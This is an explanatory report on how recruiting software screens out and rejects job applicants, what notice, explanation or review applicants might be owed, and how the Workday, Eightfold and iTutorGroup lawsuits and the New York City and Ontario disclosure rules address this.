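# Automated job rejections and the right to human review

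## How software rejects a job applicant, and what the applicant might be owed

Many employers use software to decide which job applications a person will read. A *screening tool* is software that scores, ranks, classifies or filters job applicants, and its *vendor* is the company that makes or supplies it. An *automated rejection* is one that follows from a screening tool's output without anyone assessing the application. The applicant usually learns of it through a *rejection email*, which here means any message announcing a rejection, whether a person or software made the decision or wrote the message. Such an email need not mention software, give a reason or offer a way to object, but courts, legislatures and regulators in North America and Europe have begun to consider whether it should do these things.

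Employers screen because they receive more applications than they can read. The UK's Institute of Student Employers, in *How employers are actually managing record applications* (2026), counted 38 applications per graduate vacancy two decades ago, 86 ten years later and 140 now, with a 14% rise in the last year. The institute attributes the increase to fewer vacancies, wider entry criteria and candidates using AI to produce applications.

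### From submission to rejection email

Ines, an invented applicant, applies online for a payroll job. The form opens with fixed questions, which recruiters call knockout questions. FindLaw's *Job Application Rejected Within Minutes?* gives typical ones: whether the applicant may legally work in the country, holds a particular licence, or has a set number of years' experience. The employer attaches a rule to the answers. In the recruiting software that Ashby's *Auto-Reject Applications* documents, a rule can reject an applicant whose answer is blank, equals a given value, or contains or resembles a given piece of text. The rules run once, when the applicant submits the form, in the order the employer listed them. The software doesn't check that a condition is relevant to the job. Ashby's own example is a rule against names containing the letter A, which rejects Aaron and keeps Bob. Another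 vendor's guide, Kula's *Auto-rejection rules and knockout questions*, states that its rules work "without any manual review". None of this requires AI. If a rule requires five years' experience and Ines enters four, the software rejects her within a second, whatever her CV contains.

If she passes, the software next gives her a score, a rank or a grade. Workday's *Concept* page on its HiredScore product describes grades from A to D, based on how well a CV matches the skills and qualifications in the job description. A candidate who meets or exceeds the basic requirements gets an A, and one who does not meet them gets a D. Dayforce's *View Candidate Grades* describes a system that also uses AI to give each outside applicant a letter grade, which may differ from job to job. A recruiter who disagrees can open the applicant's report card and assign a new grade. Workday cautions that people with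 a C or D "might still be a great fit". In its example, an engineering job asks for a master's degree and ten years' experience, but the recruiter comes to prefer a grade C candidate with a bachelor's degree and eight years of more relevant experience.

That recruiter had read the grade C application, but many recruiters will not get that far. An employer can set a cut-off below which the software rejects outright, but a cut-off can also arise without anyone setting it. The recruiter sorts the list by grade, or filters it to show only the top grades, and stops reading once there are enough names for a shortlist. Ines, with her C, is still an active candidate. Then the employer hires someone, and a batch process declines all the remaining applications together. Another of Workday's *Steps* guides explains how to set up this process. Ines is rejected without any recruiter considering her, even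 though no rule excluded her. This still counts as an automated rejection in the sense used here, because her grade put her below the point where the recruiter stopped reading. Whether it is also a "solely automated" decision matters a great deal in European law.

The rejection email is a separate step from the decision to reject. Recruiting software keeps a status for each application, and a change of status can trigger a message. According to Dayforce's *Overview of Notifications*, a recruiter may change the status by hand, or the system may assign "Decline" because of an answer to a screening question. In Screenloop's software, an automatic rejection sends no email unless the employer sets one up separately. A person may also make the decision and leave the email to software. According to instructions for recruiting staff at Bowdoin College, in the United States, someone picks a reason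 from a list and the system immediately sends a stock refusal signed "Primary Recruiter". The text is the same whether the reason is "does not meet job qualifications" or "not selected". In Ashby's software, by contrast, a rule can reject the applicant and staff can then open and rewrite the scheduled email.

The timing of a rejection gives the applicant little help in working out whether software made the decision. Workday's *Steps* guide to delayed notifications says the delay keeps candidates from getting a rejection the moment they apply. The candidate's page does not show the rejection until the message goes out, and a one-day delay ends at midnight. SAP says the email delay in its recruiting product is the same whether software or a recruiter disqualified the applicant. FindLaw advises applicants that a rejection within minutes almost certainly came from an automated tool, which is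 reasonable. It also lists rejection at unusual hours as a suspicious sign, but that is much weaker evidence because a recruiter's decision can go out at midnight and a knockout rejection can arrive mid-morning three working days later. The employer can often find out in seconds; Ashby's candidate records, for example, have a filter for people whom the rules rejected.

### One thousand applicants and fifty places

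Suppose 1,000 people apply for the payroll job, 200 of them are qualified, and the recruiter has time to read 50 applications. The screening tool passes 50 applications to the recruiter, and the employer rejects the other 950 unread.

If the tool is perfect, all 50 shortlisted applicants are qualified, and the other 200 − 50 = 150 qualified applicants are rejected. No tool can lower this number, because the shortlist has only 50 places. In general, with Q qualified applicants and S places, an employer must reject at least Q − S qualified people whenever Q is larger than S. If the employer instead chose 50 applicants at random, the shortlist would include 10 qualified people on average, since one applicant in five is qualified, and the other 190 would be rejected.

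| How the 50 are chosen | Qualified people passed | Qualified people rejected | Rejections a perfect tool would have avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect tool | 50 | 150 | 0 |
| Fairly good tool | 40 | 160 | 10 |
| Lottery | 10 (average) | 190 (average) | 40 (average) |

Going from a lottery to perfection therefore spares 40 qualified people, and only a longer shortlist can spare the rest.

This complicates the idea of a *wrongful rejection*, meaning the rejection of a qualified applicant. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) told job seekers that a hiring system wrongly rejected about 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. By that measure, the perfect tool in the example wrongly rejects 75%. To get down to 10%, the employer would have to pass at least 180 people to the recruiter. The error rate therefore depends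 on how many applications the employer is willing to read as well as on how good the software is.

The 160 qualified people whom the fairly good tool rejected fall into two groups. Ten were wrongly screened out, because ten places on the shortlist went to people who were not qualified. The other 150 did not fit on the shortlist, and any tool would have had to reject that many. If Ines is among the 160, she cannot tell from the totals which group she is in. She would need to know something about her own case, for instance that the software misread her dates of employment and marked her down for it. That would be an error to put right. If there was no error, she could have done the job, but so could far more people than the recruiter had time for.

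### How many employers use screening tools

Published figures run from 5% to more than 90%, mainly because the surveys measured different things.

SHRM, the American association for human resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the respondents' organisations, 39% used AI somewhere in human resources and 27% used it in recruiting. Recruiting here includes scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements, so 27% is not the share that screen applicants with AI. SHRM did not weight the answers, and it gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. Wang and colleagues quote earlier SHRM figures for AI in human resources of 26% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The apparent drop to 39% is more likely due to who answered, or how SHRM asked, than to employers abandoning the tools. AI was used in human resources at 60% of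 organisations with at least 5,000 employees, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. The share of applications that go through such software is probably higher than the share of employers that use it, since large employers presumably attract more applications.

Two American polls from early 2026 covered rejection more directly, but their results differ. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports that 73% of 1,000 human resources employees said their organisations used AI in hiring decisions, 65% said AI rejects some applicants before a person sees them, and 14% said it rejects more than half. The other poll, by Resume Genius, also had 1,000 respondents and used the same polling company, Pollfish. Bramwell's summary of it, *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (2026), reports that 79% of hiring managers said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring,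 but only 35% said they used it to screen or rank applications. When asked how much the AI decides, 19% said it screens out some candidates by rules that people set, and 6% said it can advance or reject people with limited human review. The combined 25% is well below MyPerfectResume's 65%. The wording may account for much of the gap, since a respondent could count a knockout question as AI in one poll and not in the other. MyPerfectResume also sells CV-writing help to people who worry about such software. Together, the polls suggest that a sizeable minority of American employers, and possibly a majority, let software turn some applicants away.

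The highest figure, cited by Wang and colleagues, comes from a survey that put questions to German, British and American executives in 2021. Where their companies had a recruitment management system, over 90% used it to filter or rank applicants. The figure excludes employers without such a system and includes plain filters as well as AI.

British figures are lower and mostly not about hiring. The government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) asked businesses that use AI whether they had tools that make decisions automatically without human involvement. Across all purposes, 5% did, including 8% of large ones. A company that used knockout questions but no AI would not have been asked. ONS, the UK's statistics office, found that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI in June 2026, while surveys of senior executives put the share of UK firms at about 71%. ONS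 explains that the higher estimates take a broad view of whether a firm uses any AI, while the lower ones capture direct use by workers or particular business functions. For recruitment itself, Onrec's *Rise of AI in recruitment creating trust gap between employers and jobseekers* gives a figure of 31% using AI or machine learning, from a 2024 survey by the CIPD, the British professional body for personnel managers.

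Michelle (2026), in *81% Of Job Seekers Rejected Without Human Contact*, reports that 81% of American job seekers had at some time been rejected without speaking to an interviewer. The figure includes people whose CVs a recruiter read closely and turned down, as well as people rejected by a knockout rule, so it does not measure how often software rejects applicants.

### What an applicant might be owed

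Some possible duties apply before the decision. *Advance notice* means telling applicants that the employer will use a screening tool. An *opt-out* lets applicants choose to have a person assess their application instead. *Human involvement* means that a person takes part in the decision before it is made. Ines can ask for an opt-out but not for human involvement, which depends on how the employer has arranged the work.

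Others apply after an applicant is rejected. An *adverse-outcome notice* tells the applicant what part a screening tool played. An *explanation* gives the reason this applicant was rejected, such as "The software found three years of payroll work in your CV, and the job required five." "Our software compares CVs with the job description" is only a general description of the tool. A *counterfactual explanation* states what change in the application would have changed the result. For example, with five years of payroll work, Ines would have had a B and the recruiter would have read her CV. *Correction of data* is the chance to correct wrong information held by the employer or the tool, which helps little unless the employer then reassesses the application. *Human review* means that a person looks afresh at the rejection at the applicant's request. Wang and colleagues call this an appeal. A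 recruiter who glances at Ines's grade and clicks "decline" has been involved in the decision but has not reviewed it.

These duties depend on one another. Ines cannot use an opt-out that nobody told her about before she applied, and she is unlikely to ask for a human review if she assumes a person already reviewed her application. Without an explanation, she cannot know that the software misread her dates.

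A *bias audit* is a different sort of protection, which tests across many applicants whether a tool selects some groups at lower rates than others. Individual applicants do not initiate it.

### Three positions

One view is that applicants should have individual rights to notice, an explanation, and review by a person. The practical argument is that employers seldom discover their own mistakes. They see how the people they hired turn out but not how the people they rejected would have done, so the applicant is often the only one able to notice an error. A second argument, based on respect, applies even when there is no error. Wang and colleagues draw on research that attributes much of the value of a fair procedure to the say it gives people in decisions that affect them, and job seekers in their own experiment preferred systems with such rights. The practical argument is weaker if reviewers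 simply repeat the software's answer or few applicants ask for a review, because the right then corrects few errors.

Opponents reply that the burden of these duties outweighs their benefit. At five minutes each, reading the 950 rejected applications in the example would take about 79 hours, which is the work the employer bought the tool to avoid. If one applicant in ten asked for review, it would take about eight hours, and most of those reviews would end in the same rejection because there are still only 50 places. Opponents also say that detailed explanations give away trade secrets, such as how a vendor weighs one qualification against another, and let later applicants learn which words to put in a CV. These objections are stronger against some duties than others. Adding one sentence of notice to a template takes almost no work. For knockout questions the reason may already be on file,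 since Ashby's software adds an archive reason to the profile of each applicant it rejects, and telling Ines that she failed the five-year rule reveals no trade secret. A score that a model computes from a whole CV is harder to explain, and the explanation is more likely to reveal one.

A third camp would focus on auditing the whole system. Suppose that half of the 1,000 applicants are women, that equal numbers of men and women are qualified, and that the tool passes 35 men and 15 women, or 7% and 3%. All 50 may be qualified, so a reviewer looking at one woman's rejection might find nothing wrong with it, and she could not see the pattern from her own rejection email. An audit would show the pattern, and any remedy would also reach women who never complained. But a bias audit compares groups, and Wang and colleagues point out that it does not give any individual a second look. It would not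 find Ines's misread dates unless such mistakes affected one group more than another. The lottery in the example, if run often enough, would pass a bias audit while rejecting 190 of the 200 qualified applicants.

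## Workday, Eightfold and iTutorGroup: applicants who had to sue to learn why

An applicant who suspects that a screening tool treated her unfairly usually has only her rejection email as evidence. American federal law does not generally require an employer to tell her that software was involved or to give a reason. But it lets her sue for discrimination, and if the suit survives its first stage, the other side has to hand over evidence. The applicants in the cases against iTutorGroup, Workday and Eightfold started with the little they could see from outside.

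### iTutorGroup and the second date of birth

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China, and its application form asked for a date of birth. In spring 2020 the company rejected Wendy Pincus, who was over 55. She applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview. She complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, and it sued in May 2022. The EEOC alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that more than 200 qualified applicants had lost out.

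iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023, so no court decided whether the allegation was true. It agreed to pay the rejected applicants $365,000, an average of less than $1,825 each. It also had to adopt an anti-discrimination policy, train its hiring staff and invite those applicants to apply again.

Pincus's test worked because, under the alleged rule, one answer on the form decided the outcome, so changing that answer reversed it. Ines, the payroll applicant with a grade C, could not learn much this way, because her grade may depend on everything in her CV, and where the recruiter stops reading depends on who else applied. She would also have to give the employer false information, as Pincus did, to run the test.

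This kind of filter is a knockout rule and needs no AI. That is presumably why the law firm Seyfarth Shaw could write in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that the EEOC had never itself sued over an employer's use of AI.

### Mobley's hundred rejections

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the vendor Workday in 2023. His finance degree is from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He alleged that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's platform and had been rejected every time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out his account in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He said Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job with the same requirements as the contract role he already held there. He also said he applied for a job at Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received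 the rejection at 1:50 a.m., and that other rejections arrived outside business hours.

Mobley could tell from the web addresses that Workday ran the application pages, but not which employers had switched on which features, how the software had scored him, or who got the jobs. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin had to decide whether he knew enough for the case to continue. At that stage, an American court takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and asks only whether they make the claim plausible, and Lin thought they did. Rejection emails in the middle of the night supported an inference that the decisions were automated. Rejections from many employers in several industries, all using Workday, supported an inference that the software was screening on something other than qualifications. She compared this pattern to a single employer rejecting more than a hundred qualified applicants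 like Mobley.

These inferences were enough to let the case proceed, but neither would prove the claim. A knockout rule written by the employer would also produce a rejection at 1:50 a.m., and employers who deliberately delay rejection emails remove the timing clue.

The run of rejections is stronger evidence, though how strong depends on Mobley's qualifications. In the payroll example, 50 of 1,000 applicants reached the recruiter. Someone with that 5% chance each time would have about a 1 in 170 chance of failing 100 times in a row (0.95^100), which must happen to many people in a country with millions of job seekers. But the fairly good tool in the example passed 40 of the 200 qualified applicants, or 20%. At those odds, 100 straight failures by luck are practically impossible (0.8^100 is about 1 in 5 billion), so a qualified applicant with Mobley's record would have good reason to look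 for a common cause. That cause might be race, age or a job title that the software reads badly. His own rejections cannot show which, but data on many other applicants might.

### When a vendor is liable

Mobley sued Workday, the one company his applications had in common, and not the employers. Workday replied that the discrimination statutes bind employers and that it only supplies software. But the statutes on race, age and disability all define "employer" to include "any agent" of one, and Lin held in the 2024 order that a vendor can be such an agent if employers have handed it a function that is traditionally theirs. Rejecting applicants is such a function, and it made no difference to her whether a person or a program did it.

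During argument, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, but sells it to customers who don't know. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without liability for agents, nobody would be liable in such a case.

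She also explained the limits of a vendor's liability. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and drops everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, and neither is the company whose email service carries the rejections. Workday's position differed because its software allegedly took part in the hiring decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

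Lin dismissed several other claims. She ruled that Workday was not an "employment agency", because it does not find candidates for employers. She also ruled that Mobley had not shown grounds to infer that Workday meant to discriminate, since knowing about a discriminatory effect does not amount to intending it. The surviving claim was *disparate impact*, which means that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group, whatever anyone intended.

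Ines could not apply this test to her own rejection, because the email could be identical whether a five-year rule entered by the employer or a D from a model excluded her. Only the employer is answerable for the rule, but the vendor may also be answerable for the grade. Colorado has since passed a statute on how fault is divided between vendor and employer. Under the federal discrimination laws, the division depends on facts that the vendor and the employer hold.

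### Joining a case without knowing whether it concerns you

Four more applicants over 40 joined Mobley, each reporting hundreds of applications and almost no success. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a *collective action*, which others in the same position can opt to join. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the person's application, with a result other than a recommendation to hire. That result must have either reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

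By then the suit had produced some of the information missing from the rejection emails. Workday disclosed that a feature called Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. It said each customer can turn the feature on or off. Workday still denied that it recommends or screens out anyone. It also disputed that the plaintiffs' experiences were alike, saying that they had not always met a job's minimum requirements and had received some interviews or offers through its platform.

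Lin left most of that for later. Once the evidence is in, Workday can ask her to break up the collective, and it may show that any disparity comes from employers' preferences rather than its own algorithms. She also held that applicants seeking an order to stop the practice need not show they were qualified, since the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. A disparate impact claim therefore does not depend on a wrongful rejection, though an applicant who wants money may have to say more about their qualifications.

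Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, and that notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that the definition would exclude many of them, and that the number of people allegedly harmed did not justify leaving them uninformed. But most people would not know whether the definition covered them. In its *Notice of Tentative Ruling*, the court accepted that publishing Workday's customer list might harm the company, so it proposed that people joining the case type in the employers' names themselves. An applicant had to remember where she had applied over more than five years, without knowing which of those employers had the AI turned on. The deadline was 7 March 2026, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*.

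Workday tried again to have the age claim dismissed in 2026. According to HR Dive, it argued that the federal age law protects employees, but not applicants, from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts have held. Lin refused to dismiss the claim. Those courts' rulings do not bind her court, but Workday could use them to argue a later appeal.

In her next major order, on 22 June 2026, she ruled that California's discrimination law could apply even when both the applicant and the job are outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She kept a claim that the software treats signs such as employment gaps as a stand-in for disability, but dismissed one on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for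 adding it. Workday said that the allegations are false and that its tools look only at qualifications and make no hiring decisions. As of October, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still listed the June order as the latest development. None of these rulings decides whether Workday's software discriminates.

### Eightfold and the right to see a report

The plaintiffs in the Eightfold case avoid having to prove discrimination. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued in California in January 2026 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law of 1970, and a similar state law. Congress wrote the federal act for companies that compile files on people and sell them to lenders, insurers and employers. The act calls such a company a *consumer reporting agency* and the product a *consumer report*. For employment, Kistler and Bhaumik, in *Class Action Complaint for Violations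 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, and the law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, describe a procedure that runs as follows:

1. The employer tells the applicant, in a document that contains nothing else, that it will obtain a report, and the applicant agrees in writing.
2. The employer certifies to the agency that it has done this, that it will follow the later steps and that it will not use the report to discriminate. Only then may the agency supply the report.
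3. If the employer means to reject the applicant because of the report, wholly or in part, it first sends a copy of the report and a summary of the applicant's rights.
4. The applicant can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete. The agency must investigate, make any correction and notify the employer.
5. After a reasonable wait the employer may go ahead with the rejection, and it must then send a second notice saying that it relied on the report.

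For Ines, this would mean advance notice, a chance to see the file while the job was still open, and notice of an adverse outcome. If the file credited her with three years of payroll work instead of five, she could have it corrected before the employer rejected her. The act would not give her human review or an explanation of how the employer weighed what it read. She could withhold agreement, but the procedure does not oblige the employer to assess her another way, so this is not an opt-out in the sense used here. A correct file can also produce a low score, and it is hard to see what she would dispute in that case.

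These rules apply to screening tools only if an applicant score is a consumer report. The act defines a consumer report as a communication from a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's character, reputation, "personal characteristics" or mode of living, among other things, and that someone uses or expects to use in judging eligibility for employment. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on people, for a fee, to supply such reports to others.

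Kistler and Bhaumik argue that Eightfold fits each part. It gives employers a ranked list and a Match Score from 0 to 5, in half points. Their complaint uses Eightfold's engineering blog to describe the method. The software compares the applicant's skills and job titles with the vacancy, considers what jobs the applicant might hold next, and compares the applicant with people who have done well in the post. A model trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes then combines these into a prediction of success. The complaint also quotes a privacy policy under which Eightfold takes data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub and draws inferences about attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. The plaintiffs argue that this amounts to assembling and evaluating information about personal characteristics that employers pay for and use to choose whom to hire.

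They also rely on a 2024 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that administers the act. It suggested that a company could count as a consumer reporting agency if it scores workers for employers using data from other sources, or collects such data to train the scoring algorithm. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, so courts now have little reason to follow it unless they find its reasoning persuasive.

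The plaintiffs saw almost none of this. Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for two jobs at PayPal in December 2025 through a link containing "eightfold.ai/careers". Bhaumik had to sign in through a site Eightfold controlled to apply to Microsoft, and two days later she received an automated rejection for a post in "Responsible AI". Their complaint alleges that Eightfold gathered their social media profiles, location data and internet activity, but only "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for what they believe but cannot yet prove. "They're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues," Kistler said of the companies, in a remark to the *New York Times* quoted by National Law Review.

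Eightfold denies the allegations. In a statement that National Law Review also quotes, it says it works with data that candidates deliberately share or that its customers provide. The case has moved to federal court (Akin, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026), and in April Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises the company's argument that it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use, and that the act does not cover software that analyses what applicants themselves supply. *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, a law firm's commentary, raises a possible exemption for reports that cover only a company's own dealings with the person. That exemption would be difficult to apply to information taken from LinkedIn. Mills still treated the question as undecided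 in October 2026.

The dispute therefore depends largely on where the data came from. If Eightfold scores only the CV that Kistler uploaded, its comparison with an employer's own software is fair, although the plaintiffs can still point to the other people's records in the training data. If it adds material she never submitted, it looks much more like the companies that compiled files on people in 1970, and the case for letting her see the file is stronger. Even a complete win for the plaintiffs would not cover knockout questions or any model that an employer builds and runs on its own applicants' CVs, because no outside agency would be supplying a report.

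### Is discrimination law enough?

Employers and vendors can argue that these cases make a new duty to notify applicants unnecessary. Mobley sued, and Pincus got the EEOC to sue for her, without any notice that software had screened them. Mobley could sue without explaining how Workday's software works, and he has since obtained information about it that no rejection email would contain. If he wins, an order to change the software would also help applicants who never suspected anything. The prospect of such suits gives vendors a reason to test their tools in advance, which Workday says it does.

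Only cases with visible clues come to light. Pincus's form happened to ask for a date of birth. Mobley applied after midnight, and kept applying through the same vendor's pages for about six years before he sued. An applicant whom the same software rejected three times during office hours would have had nothing to show a judge. Claims Journal reports that there has been little litigation over hiring software, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing when employers use it and partly to the complexity of such suits. The small number of cases is therefore poor evidence of how common discrimination is.

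Many job seekers suspect that software rejects them but lack the information to check. Built In cites a survey by the job site Monster in which 77% of more than 1,000 job seekers worried that software filters out their CVs before a person sees them. Some must be wrong about particular rejections, and they would learn this from an adverse-outcome notice. Such notices would spare employers some complaints and prompt others.

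Federal enforcement has also weakened. The EEOC supported Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed. But Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the guidance the agency cited on hiring algorithms was later deleted, and that President Trump ordered the agency and the Justice Department in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law. In June 2026, according to Mills, a Justice Department memorandum argued that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines conflict with the main employment discrimination statute. Fourteen state attorneys general replied in September that the doctrine remains valid. The order would not stop the EEOC from bringing another case like iTutorGroup, where the alleged rule named ages, but it leaves claims like Mobley's, about software with no such rule, largely to the states and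 to private plaintiffs, who depend more on what they can find out themselves.

Even a well-informed applicant would have no discrimination claim over an error like Ines's misread dates, unless such errors affected one group more than others. The courts are also slow. In June 2026, more than three years after Mobley sued, the court was still deciding which claims could proceed. The employers had long since filled the jobs he applied for.

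With an adverse-outcome notice, Mobley would have known which of his hundred rejections to ask about, and the people invited to join his case would have known whether it concerned them. The notice would not have proved his case, because the fact that software rejected him does not show how it treated other people. Facts like these are useful in a discrimination claim, but discrimination law does not require employers to give them to rejected applicants.

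## New York City, Ontario and California: notice before screening, and the choice to opt out

Mobley and Kistler could tell from web addresses whose software had handled their applications, but not what the software had done with them. New York City, Ontario and California require employers to give applicants some information before screening starts. New York City has enforced its law since July 2023, Ontario's took effect in January 2026, and California's duties begin on 1 January 2027. California also lets some people opt out, and some published accounts wrongly state that New York City does too.

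### New York City's notice and bias audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen applicants with an *automated employment decision tool* unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law applies to jobs at offices in the city and to remote jobs associated with those offices. At least ten business days before using the tool, employers must also tell applicants who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

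This notice is easy to miss. The city accepts a general statement on the employer's careers page, which need not mention any particular job. Once the statement has been up for ten business days, the employer can run the tool on applicants for a job it advertised that morning. Ines could apply and be rejected within the hour, and the employer would have complied without sending her any notice.

Under the statute, the notice must also let a candidate request "an alternative selection process or accommodation". Rules from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, require instructions for making such a request but do not require the employer to provide an alternative. The employer may refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires an accommodation. Two sources overstate this right. NYSSCPA's *Opting out of AI Screening of Job Applications Comes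 with Risks*, from a New York accountants' society, tells readers that the law allows job seekers to opt out, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), from a law firm, refers to a right to "opt out".

The law also covers fewer tools than its name suggests. Under the department's rules, it covers a tool only if a computer at least partly chose which inputs count or how much weight each one gets. The five-year rule that the payroll employer typed in does not seem to meet that test, so the employer could use it to reject Ines without notice. A grade from a trained model does meet the test, but the law then applies only if the employer relies on the grade alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties.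 Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that if a hiring manager in practice paid most attention to the software's output, it is unclear how anyone would find out.

For a tool that selects applicants, the bias audit calculates each group's *impact ratio* by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. In the earlier example, where the tool passed 35 of 500 men and 15 of 500 women, the rates are 7% and 3%, so the women's impact ratio is 3/7, or about 0.43. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The city sets no minimum, so an employer could publish the 0.43 and keep using the tool, although anyone who sued could use the figure as evidence. The audit has to compare only sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two. It need not cover age, so it might not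 have given the over-40s in the Workday case any information relevant to their claim.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead counts how many people in each group scored above the median, and this can hide the disparity completely. Suppose 250 of the 500 men and 250 of the 500 women score above the median. The impact ratio is then 1.00, but the payroll recruiter reads only the 50 highest-scoring applications, and 35 of those could be from men and 15 from women.

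### Looking for the notices

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for the audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). The researchers then checked the results and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices across 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

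These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might send its notices by email, which the students would not have seen because they did not submit applications. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for when an outsider finds nothing and cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. Likewise, if Ines finds no notice, she cannot conclude that a person will read her CV.

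A longer search had similar results. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for audits from July 2023 to early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. These covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The law requires a new audit each year while the tool is in use, but they found 2024 follow-up reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

The published results look fairly good, possibly because employers with bad ones kept them private. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fines for non-compliance at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit can cost far more.

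Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. An audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low, so this conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to. They also doubt many of the figures, because 83% of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants and some used randomly generated scores instead of real ones.

The city has done little to check compliance. DLA Piper summarises a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, which covered enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies' audits and identified at least 17 potential problems. The department relies on complaints, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to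 the city's 311 hotline were misrouted and never reached the department.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, advise employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, which would benefit their firm, DCI, because it sells bias audits. Even with a better hotline, applicants who received no notice will have difficulty complaining, because the city asks for the name and type of the tool, which they are unlikely to know.

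### Ontario's job postings

Ontario's rule is simpler and leaves employers less room to exempt themselves. Since 1 January 2026, section 8.4 of the province's Employment Standards Act has required employers with 25 or more employees to disclose in publicly advertised job postings any use of AI to screen, assess or select applicants. Wilson (2026) explains in *Should rejected job candidates be given a chance to respond?* that the duty applies whether the AI plays a small or a central part. Applicants do not have to search for the notice, because it is in the job posting.

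Employers responded quickly. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that the share of Ontario postings mentioning AI rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026. The average in nine other advanced economies was 7% in May. In Ontario, the share rose in all 48 occupations the lab tracks. In the rest of Canada, it rose from 4% to 12%, partly because big retailers used the same disclosure in other provinces.

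The lab's tracker looks for terms such as "machine learning" anywhere in a posting, so the 28% includes jobs that call for AI skills, which presumably account for most of the original 9%. But it misses AI screening by small employers, which are exempt, and by any larger ones that have not complied. The 28% is therefore not the share of employers that screen with AI, and the lab thinks it probably understates how common AI is in hiring.

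The notices have probably not changed what applicants do. Outside the tech sector, postings that mentioned AI drew about as many applications per day in 2026 as postings that did not. Yet in a 2023 Pew survey cited by NYSSCPA, two-thirds of American adults said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. Ontario's applicants may have missed the notice, or may have needed a job too much to be put off by it. The comparison is also rough, because employers that disclose AI are probably larger and might have attracted more applicants than the rest if they had not disclosed it.

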